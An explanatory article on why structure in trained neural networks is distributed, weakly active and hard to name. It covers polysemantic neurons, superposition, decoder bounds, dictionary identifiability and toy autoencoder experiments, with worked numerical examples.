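# Distributed and weakly active structure in trained neural networks, and why it is hard to name

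## What it means for structure in a network to be distributed, weakly active and hard to name

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error of each answer and shifts every constant slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds the function works, often very well, but no engineer chose what any one constant is for. Training also doesn't label the regularities that the network picks up from its data, such as French text tending to continue in French or an opening bracket needing a closing one. Interpretability is the field that looks for these regularities inside the network and tries to describe them.

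Much of what networks learn seems to involve many components at once, to matter on very few inputs, or to appear only as small values among larger ones. It is then unclear what a label should apply to. Naming a regularity is easy when it is located in one component, produces a large value whenever it applies, and matches a word people already use. Researchers have found some components like that.

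### Weights, neurons and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called the residual stream and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Attention layers carry information from one word to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons, work on one word at a time.

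The residual stream of a large model has thousands of entries, but this example uses one with only two, currently (2, 1), and an MLP layer of three neurons. Each neuron multiplies the two entries by its own incoming weights and adds the results. It outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative, a function called ReLU.

- Neuron A has incoming weights (1, 1), so its sum is 2 + 1 = 3 and it outputs 3.
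- Neuron B has (1, −1), so it outputs 1.
- Neuron C has (−1, 1), which gives −1, so it outputs 0.

The layer's activations on this input are therefore (3, 1, 0). Each neuron multiplies its activation by its outgoing weights. If those weights are (0.5, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C, the layer's output is 3 × (0.5, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 0 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 1). The layer adds this to the residual stream, which becomes (3.5, 2).

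On a different input, (1, 2), the twelve weights stay the same and the activations change to (3, 0, 1). Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compared the weights to the program in a conventional computer. The comparison still holds, because the weights store what the network has learned and the activations are what one input produces. Neuron A has the value 3 on both inputs, so an observer who watched only A could not tell the two inputs apart.

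Papers define "neuron" differently. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the word only for the numbers that come straight out of the nonlinear step in an MLP layer, and excludes the entries of the residual stream. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) applies it to every output coordinate of a network's affine maps. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about meaning because the nonlinear step acts on those numbers one at a time, which gives at least some reason to expect training to line meaningful quantities up with them.

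A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French. If the network represents the feature linearly, the feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, one for each dimension of the activations. The activations contain this list scaled in proportion to how strongly the property is present.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Descriptions of hidden structure often conflate four properties. Structure can be spread over neurons, so that only their joint activations carry it, or over weights, so that many of them together produce it. It can also be rarely active, which refers to how often it is active, or weakly active, which refers to how strongly. None of these properties implies another, as four invented cases show.

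| Case | Neurons | Weights | Active on | Size when active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness of an image: one shared weight, applied at each of 100 patches, with a neuron per patch | 100 | 1 | nearly every image | about 1 |
| "This text is in French", in a half-French collection: one neuron sums 5,000 small contributions | 1 | 5,000 | half of inputs | about 1 |
| A rare written character that has an input line of its own | 1 | 1 | one input in a million | 10 |
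| A capital letter at the start, also with its own input line | 1 | 1 | half of inputs | 0.02 |

Whether the last two cases differ in size depends on which of two common measures is used. One is the magnitude of the activation when the structure is present. The other is its share of the variance, meaning how much of the overall variation in activations it accounts for across all inputs. A neuron that takes the value *a* on a fraction *p* of inputs and zero elsewhere has variance *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). For the rare character that is about 100 × 0.000001, or 0.0001. For the capital letter it is 0.0004 × 0.25, which is also 0.0001. A method that ranks structure by variance therefore cannot distinguish a neuron that activates strongly on almost no inputs from one that activates weakly on half of them, and it would discard both early.

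### From distributed representations to polysemantic neurons

The idea of distributed representation long predates language models. The connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, gave it its standard form in the 1980s. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with local representation, in which each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit takes part in representing many entities.

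In their account of memory, a network stores a new item by changing a very large number of weights very slightly, so no single weight holds the item. When the item's pattern comes up again, the small changes all push the same way and add up. For an unrelated pattern, some changes help and others hinder, so they mostly cancel. (Ten thousand changes of 0.01 sum to 100 if they agree in sign, but typically to around 1 in magnitude if their signs are random.) A pattern that is not currently active has no particular location, since the network re-creates it from weights that also serve many other patterns. This overlap is useful for related items. For example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also change its predictions about gorillas, because the two patterns share units.

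Hinton and colleagues also argued that broad, unspecific units can be more precise than narrow ones. Suppose each of *n* units responds to any point in a zone of radius *r* in a *k*-dimensional space. As a point moves along a line, the set of active units changes whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone, and the number of zones it crosses grows with the number of zone centres within *r* of the line. Accuracy is therefore proportional to *n r*^(*k*−1), so in six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times more accurate. The items must be sparse, however, because if many points fall in the same zones at once, the pattern of active units no longer shows which combination is present. Sparsity is also central to later theories of superposition.

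Hinton and colleagues noted that a local unit gives the theorist a "handle", and that attaching an arbitrary name to a distributed pattern seems intuitively harder, though they denied that this made the scheme less efficient. Touretzky and Hinton met this difficulty in practice when they built an interpreter for if-then rules in a network where both the symbols and the rules were distributed. They could manipulate symbols, but less easily than with one unit per symbol.

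Philosophers came to dispute whether such patterns have proper names at all. Smolensky held that what traditional theories represent with one symbol, a network typically represents with a large number of "subsymbols", the activities of individual units. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that a subsymbolic theory still postulates representations, only finer-grained ones, and that classical theories had long used fine-grained features too. Their main argument was about the structure of thought. The ability to understand one thought comes with the ability to understand related ones, so anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They explained this by symbols that combine under rules, and concluded that a network could at best be the hardware that implements such a symbol system.

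The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two replies that seem to seriously weaken the argument. Chalmers pointed out that it proves too much, since it would also rule out networks built specifically to implement a symbol system. Others observed that classical programs do not guarantee the pairing either, because that depends on which rules the programmer picks. Today's language models handle both sentences easily, but this does not show what happens inside them. Whether a network implements a symbol system is still an open question, and it matters for naming. If it does, each pattern that matters has a name one level up, and the task is to match the patterns to their names. If not, a symbol may be only an approximate summary of what the units do, and some regularities may have no symbol.

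The little evidence available from trained networks at the time suggested that they spread representations across many units. The encyclopedia gives the example of NETtalk, an early text-processing network, which developed one characteristic pattern for vowels and another for consonants across all its hidden units, rather than a single unit for each.

Researchers returned to the question in a more practical form when they began inspecting individual neurons in large trained networks. Many neurons in image models had a clear meaning, but others responded to several apparently unrelated things. Chris Olah and colleagues described these polysemantic neurons in 2020. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a language-model neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage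 and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recount that such neurons led to the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

### Composition and superposition

"Distributed" covers two different arrangements. In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, which shares its title with the 1986 chapter, Olah (2023) distinguishes them using a set of codes for coloured shapes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. Each code uses neurons that are either on or off to represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes.

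A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per object. The code is very flexible, even if it looks wasteful. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time, and a later neuron can pick out any set of objects with a weighted sum.

A compositional code uses eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and turns on two at a time. It represents the object by combining independent parts, each with its own meaning. This saves neurons but limits what a later neuron can compute from them. Suppose a later neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. Let *b*, *w*, *c* and *t* be its weights from the black, white, circle and triangle neurons, and θ its firing threshold. The first two requirements are *b* + *c* > θ and *w* + *t* > θ, so the four weights sum to more than 2θ. The other two are *b* + *t* ≤ θ and *w* + *c* ≤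 θ, so the same weights sum to at most 2θ. This is a contradiction, so no choice of weights works. Hinton and colleagues made the same point earlier about pairs of coordinates in a plane.

A dense code uses only four neurons and assigns each of their sixteen on-off patterns to one object. Superposition is at its maximum because unrelated objects share all the same neurons. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity cannot pick out most colours and shapes, and the code has no sensible way to represent something in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

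Olah argues that these codes differ along two dimensions, composition and superposition, rather than on one scale from less to more distributed, and that the two compete for the same patterns of activity. With *m* on-off neurons there are 2^*m* patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2^*n* patterns, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 2^*m* items. Networks can mix composition and superposition because most features are absent most of the time, which leaves many patterns free to represent something else. Thorpe's remaining code mixes them by using neurons A and B together for green, and D and E together for square. Colours share neurons with other colours and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape.

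*From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features are good candidates for superposition, whereas frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. This is only a tendency, and the rare character in the table above is an exception because it had its own neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic study that first appeared in 2024, treats superposition as one subtype of distributed representation, which fits Olah's division.

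### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several things without superposition, though such a neuron is often taken as a sign of it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition with two conditions, neither of which refers to neurons. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that the inner product of the two directions (the sum of their entries multiplied pairwise) is not zero. A single decoder, which is any rule that recovers feature values from the activations, must also recover all the features to within a stated tolerance.

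Suppose two neurons store two features, the first along (1, 0) and the second along (0, 1), so that each neuron has one meaning. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both features and counts as polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, since their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and rotating back recovers both values exactly. Each feature still has its own dimension, but measuring one neuron at a time no longer isolates it.

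Such a rotation loses no information in the residual stream. In an MLP layer it can, because the cut-off would remove negative values, but polysemantic neurons can still arise there without superposition. A layer that has to multiply two numbers *x* and *y* can use the identity *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, with some neurons devoted to *x* + *y* and others to *x* − *y*. A neuron devoted to *x* + *y* responds when either *x* or *y* is large, even though the layer has only two quantities to represent.

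By contrast, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* stores three colours in two dimensions: red along (1, 0), green along (−0.5, 0.87) and blue along (−0.5, −0.87). These directions do overlap, with an inner product of −0.5 between each pair. A decoder can still work if it measures along each direction and replaces negative results with zero. Pure red gives 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue, which become zero. The decoder fails when all three colours are fully present, because the directions sum to (0, 0), which is also the code for no colour, so it can't distinguish white from black.

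*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes polysemanticity, distributed representation and superposition by the evidence each claim needs. One neuron is enough to demonstrate polysemanticity, and one feature is enough to demonstrate a distributed representation. Superposition is a claim about a whole layer, so establishing it conclusively requires identifying more features than the layer has neurons. The gap between observing polysemanticity and establishing superposition, its usual explanation, is one reason a dispute could reopen in October 2026 over whether neurons in language models are readable after all.

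### What counts as a name

Here, a name is a single neuron, direction or word that identifies one structure and nothing else. A neuron is a direction with a single nonzero entry, so any structure that has its own neuron also has its own direction, but a structure with its own direction often has no neuron of its own. A word may describe what a neuron or direction responds to, or it may be the word that an internal vector makes the model more likely to produce, but it does not locate anything in the network.

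In the examples above, a word, a direction and a neuron do not always occur together. In Thorpe's mixed code, "green" has a word and a direction (A plus B) but no neuron. The *x* + *y* neuron has a direction, but no everyday word fits it. In the dense code, a colour generally has a word but no direction or neuron.

A proposed name should apply when, and only when, the structure is present. Intervening on what the name refers to should also change what the structure controls, and the effect should be predictable from the name. Researchers can intervene on a neuron by setting its activation by hand, or on a direction by adding a multiple of it to the activations, a method called steering.

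Even the first two tests are hard to run on structure that is rare or weakly active. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 99% chance of containing no instance of a structure that occurs once in a million inputs. A candidate name for that structure that wrongly applies to just one input in 10,000 will be wrong roughly a hundred times for each time it is right. For weakly active structure, a threshold low enough to catch an activation of 0.02 may also catch a lot of noise.

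Passing both tests does not prove that a network has a feature or uses it. In the local code, a weighted sum over the neurons for red objects detects red perfectly, although Olah remarks that it hardly makes sense to say the code has a "red" feature. *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing* describes a food-serving machine with a node wired to a small lamp that turns red for pie, green for salad, yellow for noodles and brown for steak. The lamp always shows the right color, but the machine would serve the same meals without it.

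Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a finer, six-level scale, from "some decoder can read it" to "the account predicts what happens in situations it was not fitted to". The first two tests belong near the bottom of that scale and the third near the top. The levels are not strictly ordered, though, because a feature's value may be readable even when its direction cannot be determined.

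Overlap also does the most harm in the third test. In the rotated code, adding to the first feature's direction raises that feature and leaves the second alone, so the direction passes. Adding to a single neuron moves both features, so the neuron fails. In the three-colour code, even the directions fail. If we start from pure blue, which reads 1 for blue, and add one unit of red, the red reading rises only to 0.5 and the blue reading falls to 0.5.

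## The mathematics of storing more features than dimensions

A layer with *m* dimensions can hold at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more than *m* features, some of their directions must overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up part of others. This overlap can still be worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. The benefit depends on how rare the features are and on the decoder.

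### The two conditions

Suppose a layer stores *d* features as a weighted sum of their directions:

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …, with one term per feature.

Here *h* is the activation vector, which has *m* entries, *f*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* on the current input and *w*ᵢ is its direction. A decoder's score on one feature is

*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate) / (variance of the feature).

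A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average.

The definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Stated with a tolerance ε, its two conditions for a set of features are:

- **Overlap.** For every feature *i* in the set, there is another feature *j* in the set such that the inner product of *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ is not zero.
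- **Recoverability.** A single decoder reaches *R*² ≥ 1 − ε on every feature in the set.

The overlap condition rules out the rotated code of the previous section, and the recoverability condition rules out directions so crowded that the values are lost. Prieto and colleagues also call superposition linear if a weighted sum of the entries of *h* plus a constant recovers the values accurately enough, and nonlinear if only some other decoder does.

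Two features in two dimensions can meet both conditions if their directions are slightly less than 90 degrees apart, so the definition alone does not imply more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues measure that separately, by dividing the number of recoverable features by the number of dimensions, *m*. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions.

### Two features in one dimension

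In the smallest case, *h* is a single number and the two features have directions 1 and −1, so *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. Each feature is independently present (value 1) with probability *p* and otherwise absent (value 0). The ReLU decoder estimates *f*₁ as *h* and *f*₂ as −*h*, and replaces negative estimates with zero.

| *f*₁, *f*₂ | Probability | At *p* = 0.05 | *h* | Estimates | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
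| 0, 0 | (1 − *p*)² | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | *p*² | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The decoder is wrong only when both features are present and cancel, so its average error is 2*p*². Keeping only *f*₁ and always estimating *f*₂ as zero gives an error of 1 whenever *f*₂ is present, or *p* on average. At *p* = 0.05, the average error is 0.005 for sharing the dimension and 0.05 for keeping one feature. The advantage of sharing grows as features become rarer, because the probability that both are present falls faster than the probability that *f*₂ is present. At *p* = 0.001, the average error from sharing is 500 times smaller.

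This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing, because the network that keeps one feature could output the missing feature's average instead of zero. Its error would then be *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0475, and sharing would give a lower error whenever *p* is below 1/3 rather than 1/2.

When the two features share a dimension, each has error *p*² and variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the ReLU decoder's score is 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), or about 0.947 at *p* = 0.05. The two features therefore count as being in superposition at a tolerance of 0.1, but this decoder falls just short of the 0.95 needed at a tolerance of 0.05.

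A linear decoder does much worse. The score of the best linear estimate of *f*₁ is its squared correlation with *h*. The covariance of *f*₁ and *h* is *p*(1 − *p*) and the variance of *h* is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the score is

[*p*(1 − *p*)]² / [*p*(1 − *p*) × 2*p*(1 − *p*)] = 1/2.

Any linear estimate that rises when *f*₁ is present must fall when *f*₂ is present, and it cannot set the negative values to zero. It leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are, because the probability cancels. The total error is *p*(1 − *p*), the same as from keeping one feature and always guessing the average of the other.

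Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved a general version of this result in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In their model, where features take positive and negative values equally often, a linear decoder can remove an amount of error proportional to *pm*, and overlapping directions do not improve on that. If the decoder instead raises each reading to an odd power *r* above 1, the amount can grow to the order of *pm*^*r*, as long as each feature appears in fewer than about one in *m*^*r* inputs and there are more than *m*^*r* features. With ten dimensions and a cubic decoder, that is on the order of 1,000*p* rather than 10*p*. For less rare features, their upper and lower bounds differ, so the size of the gain is not yet known.

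### Three directions in a plane

In the three-colour code of the previous section, with red, green and blue at 120 degrees to one another, the ReLU decoder recovers a single colour exactly, at any strength, but outputs zero for every colour when all three are equally present. It makes a milder error on pairs. If red and green are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the decoder outputs both colours at half strength.

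Suppose each of the three colours is independently present on 5% of inputs. Then about 99.3% of inputs contain one colour or none, about 0.7% contain two, and one input in 8,000 contains all three.

The two-colour error comes from the decoder. A better decoder avoids it by finding the nonnegative strengths that reproduce *h* with the smallest total. Equal amounts of all three colours cancel, so every candidate for red plus green has the form (1 + *t*, 1 + *t*, *t*). The total is smallest at *t* = 0, which gives the right answer. The three-colour error comes from the code itself. Strengths of (3, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 0) produce the same *h*, so no decoder can distinguish them if both can occur.

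This code also shows why a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent. A linear probe is a linear decoder that researchers train to detect one named property. Suppose that at most two colours are present, at any strengths. Red is then absent exactly when *h* lies in the 120-degree wedge between the green and blue directions, edges included. A linear probe divides the plane with a straight line, and no straight line can separate this wedge from the rest of the plane. Every linear probe for red therefore fails on some inputs, even though the smallest-total decoder recovers the strength of red exactly.

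### How much overlap is unavoidable

For any *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, with *d* larger than *m*, the squared inner products between different directions sum to at least

*d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*,

with each pair counted twice. The proof that Shi and colleagues give is short. Write all the inner products in a *d* × *d* matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to *d*. Because the directions lie in *m* dimensions, at most *m* of the eigenvalues are nonzero. The squares of *m* numbers with a fixed sum are smallest in total when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues sum to at least *m* × (*d*/*m*)² = *d*²/*m*. That total is also the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the *d* ones on the diagonal leaves *d*²/*m* − *d*, which is the bound.

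For five features in two dimensions, the minimum total squared overlap is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. A regular pentagon reaches this minimum. Each of its directions has a squared overlap of about 0.095 with each of its two neighbours and 0.655 with each of the other two. These add up to 1.5 per direction, or 7.5 across all five. The three colours also reach their minimum of 1.5.

The bound implies a minimum error for a decoder that measures each feature along its own direction. If the features are uncorrelated and all have variance σ², this decoder's total error is at least σ²*d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. For the pentagon that is 7.5σ², which is worse than the 5σ² from guessing each feature's average. A linear decoder that can measure along other directions does better, but its error is still at least σ²(*d* − *m*), or 3σ² for the pentagon. The average *R*² of a linear decoder therefore cannot exceed *m*/*d* for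 such features. With ten times as many features as dimensions, it is at most 0.1.

None of this limits nonlinear decoders. The three-colour code has as much overlap as the bound requires, and the ReLU decoder still recovers single colours perfectly. Even a linear decoder with a low *R*² can reliably detect whether a feature is present. Take 10,000 on-off features in 1,000 dimensions, each independently present on one input in a thousand, so that about ten are active at a time. If the directions are evenly spread, the inner products have a magnitude of about 0.03, and the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others sum to 9. Interference then has a variance of about 9 × 0.001 = 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. A threshold of 0.5 is more than five standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so a linear decoder that uses it is almost always right about whether the feature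 is present. But the variance of the feature is only 0.001, a ninth of the variance of the interference, and the average *R*² of linear decoders can't rise above 0.1.

Overlap can help when features occur together, but the bound treats all overlap as harmful. Suppose two features always have the same value *f* and share one dimension, each with direction 1/√2. Then *h* = √2 × *f*, and measuring along either direction gives *f* exactly, half from the feature itself and half from the other one. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. It needs smaller weights than a code that keeps features apart, so it becomes more common under weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. Their evidence includes small networks trained on records of which words appear in passages of real text. Related features may therefore end up with similar directions because the overlap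 is useful, rather than because the layer has too few dimensions to separate them.

### Linear and sparse decoders

These examples measure average error. A stricter standard is a guarantee for every input on which at most *k* of the *d* features are active. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this standard to separate linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same claim. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear decoder can also recover the feature values from the activations.

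Features that are linearly represented but not necessarily linearly accessible need on the order of *k* log(*d*/*k*) dimensions. This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a signal with few nonzero entries from fewer measurements than it has entries. With suitable directions, a decoder can recover the feature values exactly by finding the set of values that reproduces *h* and has the smallest sum of absolute values. The smallest-total decoder for the three colours uses this method for nonnegative values.

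A single linear decoder needs more dimensions. One way to build a code for it is to assign each feature a random direction with entries of ±1/√*m*. If the inner product of every two directions is below ε/*k* in magnitude, then *k* active features with values between −1 and 1 can change the decoder's reading of any feature by at most ε. Random directions in *m* dimensions typically have inner products of around 1/√*m*, so *m* must be on the order of *k*²/ε², times a factor of log *d* so that the bound holds for every pair at once.

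Garg and colleagues proved that a more careful choice cannot do much better, even if the decoder reads each feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Their proof uses the matrix of inner products between the reading and storing directions. Its rank is at most *m*, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. If *m* is too small, every large block of such a matrix contains a sizeable off-diagonal entry, so some row contains at least 2*k* such entries. At least *k* of these have the same sign, and an input with exactly *k* of the corresponding features active pushes that row's reading past the tolerance.

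The table shows how the formulas grow for a million features. The formulas omit unknown constants, so the numbers show growth, not real layer sizes.

| Guarantee | Formula | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for a sparse decoder | *k* ln(*d*/*k*) | 115 | 216 |
| Necessary for a linear decoder | (*k*²/ln *k*) ln(*d*/*k*) | 500 | 1,445 |
| Enough for a linear decoder | *k*² ln *d* | 1,382 | 5,526 |

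In both cases the width depends only logarithmically on the number of features, so that number can grow exponentially with the layer's width under either decoder. The decoders differ in how many features can be active at once. Doubling this number, *k*, roughly doubles the width required for a sparse decoder and roughly quadruples the width sufficient for a linear one.

Garg and colleagues also showed that adding a constant and a ReLU to each linear reading does not substantially reduce the width needed in the worst case. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU helped a lot on average but failed on the one input with both features present. Which result matters for a trained network depends on how often the difficult combinations occur in its inputs. Guarantees for sparse decoders also require suitable directions, which training may not produce.

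The distinction between representation and accessibility has a more direct consequence for naming, because a feature can be stored along one direction and read along another. Suppose a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (10, 1). Measuring along (1, −10) recovers "cat" exactly, since it gives 1 for the cat direction and 10 − 10 = 0 for the happy direction. Measuring along (0, 1) recovers "happy". The storing and reading directions for "cat" are about 84 degrees apart, and Garg and colleagues proved that the two can be almost at right angles for every feature in a large code. Which direction to use depends on whether the goal is to change the feature or measure it. Adding the storing direction (1, 0) to the activations raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged, whereas adding the reading direction (1, −10) raises "cat" by 101 and lowers "happy" by 10.

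Such extreme cases need long vectors. If the storing and reading vectors must both have length 1 and the readings must be accurate, the two vectors have to nearly coincide. How far apart they are in a given network therefore has to be measured, and a probe's success at detecting a feature isn't enough to determine it.

### Storing features and computing with them

A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives, which takes a much larger layer than storing them does. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks whose outputs are new on-off features, each true when two particular input features are both present. One output might be "this text is in French and mentions Paris". If only a few of the *d*′ outputs are true at a time, storing them takes on the order of log *d*′ dimensions, but Adler and Shavit proved that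 computing them takes at least on the order of √(*d*′ log *d*′) neurons.

The lower bound is essentially a counting argument. One architecture must be able to produce the *d*′ outputs in any order, depending on how its parameters are set. Each of the *d*′! possible orders needs different parameter values, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(*d*′!) bits. For a million outputs, that is about 18.5 million bits. A fixed number of layers with *m* × *m* weights, each stored to a fixed precision, holds a number of bits proportional to *m*². Ignoring constants, *m* must then be about 4,300, compared with about 20 for storage. A version of the argument covers networks that make some errors.

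They also built a network that comes close to this limit when at most two inputs are active. In its simplest part, each output gets a random set of neurons, and both of its input features send 1 to every neuron in that set. Each neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 if only one is. The sets overlap, which causes some stray activations, but a later layer averages over each set and removes them with a threshold. Each neuron belongs to the sets of many outputs, so none computes a single "and", and labels for individual neurons would miss this simple logic.

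The lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle a family of tasks, but a network built for one task can be much smaller. Shi and colleagues describe a construction that makes all *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairwise combinations of *d* features readable with a width that grows roughly as √*d*. Adler and Shavit's results are also limited to on-off features, and the resources their construction needs grow exponentially with the number of active inputs. The results still cast doubt on whether the exponential capacity for storage carries over to computation. Adler and Shavit consider the number of parameters a good estimate of how many features a network computes.

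Shi and colleagues report that a linear decoder built from the weights can approximately read the "and" of every pair of features from some randomly initialised, untrained layers. Finding such a combination with a probe in a trained network therefore does not show that the network learned it or uses it.

### When activations determine the directions

The discussion so far assumed known directions, but researchers studying a trained network usually have only the activations and must infer both the directions and the values. This can be impossible even when the directions don't overlap. Suppose a layer stores two features along perpendicular directions, and their values vary on every input, following independent bell curves of equal width. The activations then form a round cloud, which any other pair of perpendicular directions fits equally well, so no amount of data identifies the right pair.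 Sparsity makes room for more features, and it can also reveal their directions. If at most one of the two features is active at a time, the activations lie on two lines along those directions.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) extend the idea behind their result on linear decoders to more features than dimensions. A dictionary here is a list of directions together with a rule that gives each direction's value on each input. They assume that one dictionary reproduces the activations exactly with at most *K* active entries per input, that its directions are separated well enough for the values to be recoverable, and that every set of *K* features occurs together with enough variety in their values. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same kind is equally good. None can use fewer active entries, and any dictionary with fewer directions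 must use at least twice as many active entries on some inputs.

Their illustration is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". That one word is enough until the person sees a tree alone and needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel half of the first. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would also make a vocabulary of two, but describing the lone tree would take only one of them.

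The theorem's strong conclusion depends on strong assumptions. On-off features do not vary enough to satisfy them when *K* is 2 or more, and strictly speaking, no finite collection of inputs satisfies them either. With a million features and *K* = 10, there are about 10⁵³ sets of ten features to observe. Peng and colleagues remark that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against its premise, since the dictionaries researchers learn in practice vary from one attempt to the next. They respond with a second theorem, about dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Under further conditions on the data, these dictionaries recover the most prevalent features first and add others as they grow. If this is right, such a method would find rarely active features last.

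Identifying the features also depends on the activations being a weighted sum of them. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, as part of a three-step argument. First, networks trained to classify recover the underlying variables of their data up to a linear map. Second, sparse coding, which fits directions and sparse values together, can undo that map. Third, because the true features are unknown, tests of how well people understand the results show whether the recovery worked.

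*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, tested the additive assumption on an image model. Adding the model's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gave a result close to its activations for a picture of both, and ten further examples supported the pattern. The paper also points out that addition alone cannot distinguish "a blue triangle and a red square" from "a blue square and a red triangle", because both have the same four parts.

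Klindt and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the first two steps. The theorem behind the first step assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are variables, whereas superposition means that it has fewer. The theorem also assumes that training reached the best possible solution. The third step is a problem for naming because it treats the true features as perfectly interpretable and any mixture of them as less so. If a network has learned a regularity that matches no human concept, people could score the correct direction lower than a mixture that happens to resemble something familiar.

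Even in an ideal setting, a feature can be perfectly readable while the data leave its direction undetermined. Suppose that every French text in a collection is about cooking and every text about cooking is in French. The two features then always have the same value *f*, and together they contribute *f* × (*w*₁ + *w*₂) to the activations. A decoder can read whether a text is in French from that contribution. But only the sum of the two directions affects the activations, so *w*₁ could be any vector, as long as *w*₂ makes up the difference. Peng and colleagues give perfect co-occurrence as their example of why identification needs assumptions about the data. "French" and "cooking" would be equally good names for the combined direction, and choosing between them would require a French text about something else or a text about cooking in another language.

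## Small networks trained on known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a proposed direction against, so researchers train a small network on features, or at least a task, that they invented. They then compare what the network stored with what they put in.

### The toy autoencoder

The best-known experiment of this kind is the 2022 autoencoder in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each input is a list *x* of *n* invented feature values. A value is zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A weight matrix *W* compresses the list into *m* numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and its transpose expands them again:

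*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

Column *i* of *W* is the direction of feature *i*, so the experimenters could read every direction from the weights. The constants *b* let the network output the average value of a feature it does not represent, or subtract a little from each estimate to remove weak interference. Training reduces the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² over all features, where the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error on feature *i* counts.

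Elhage and colleagues varied the features' rarity through *S* and their importance through *I*. They trained networks with two dimensions on five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. In a larger network, with 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions first and the most important ones last. Without the ReLU, features in the same network never shared dimensions, however rare they were.

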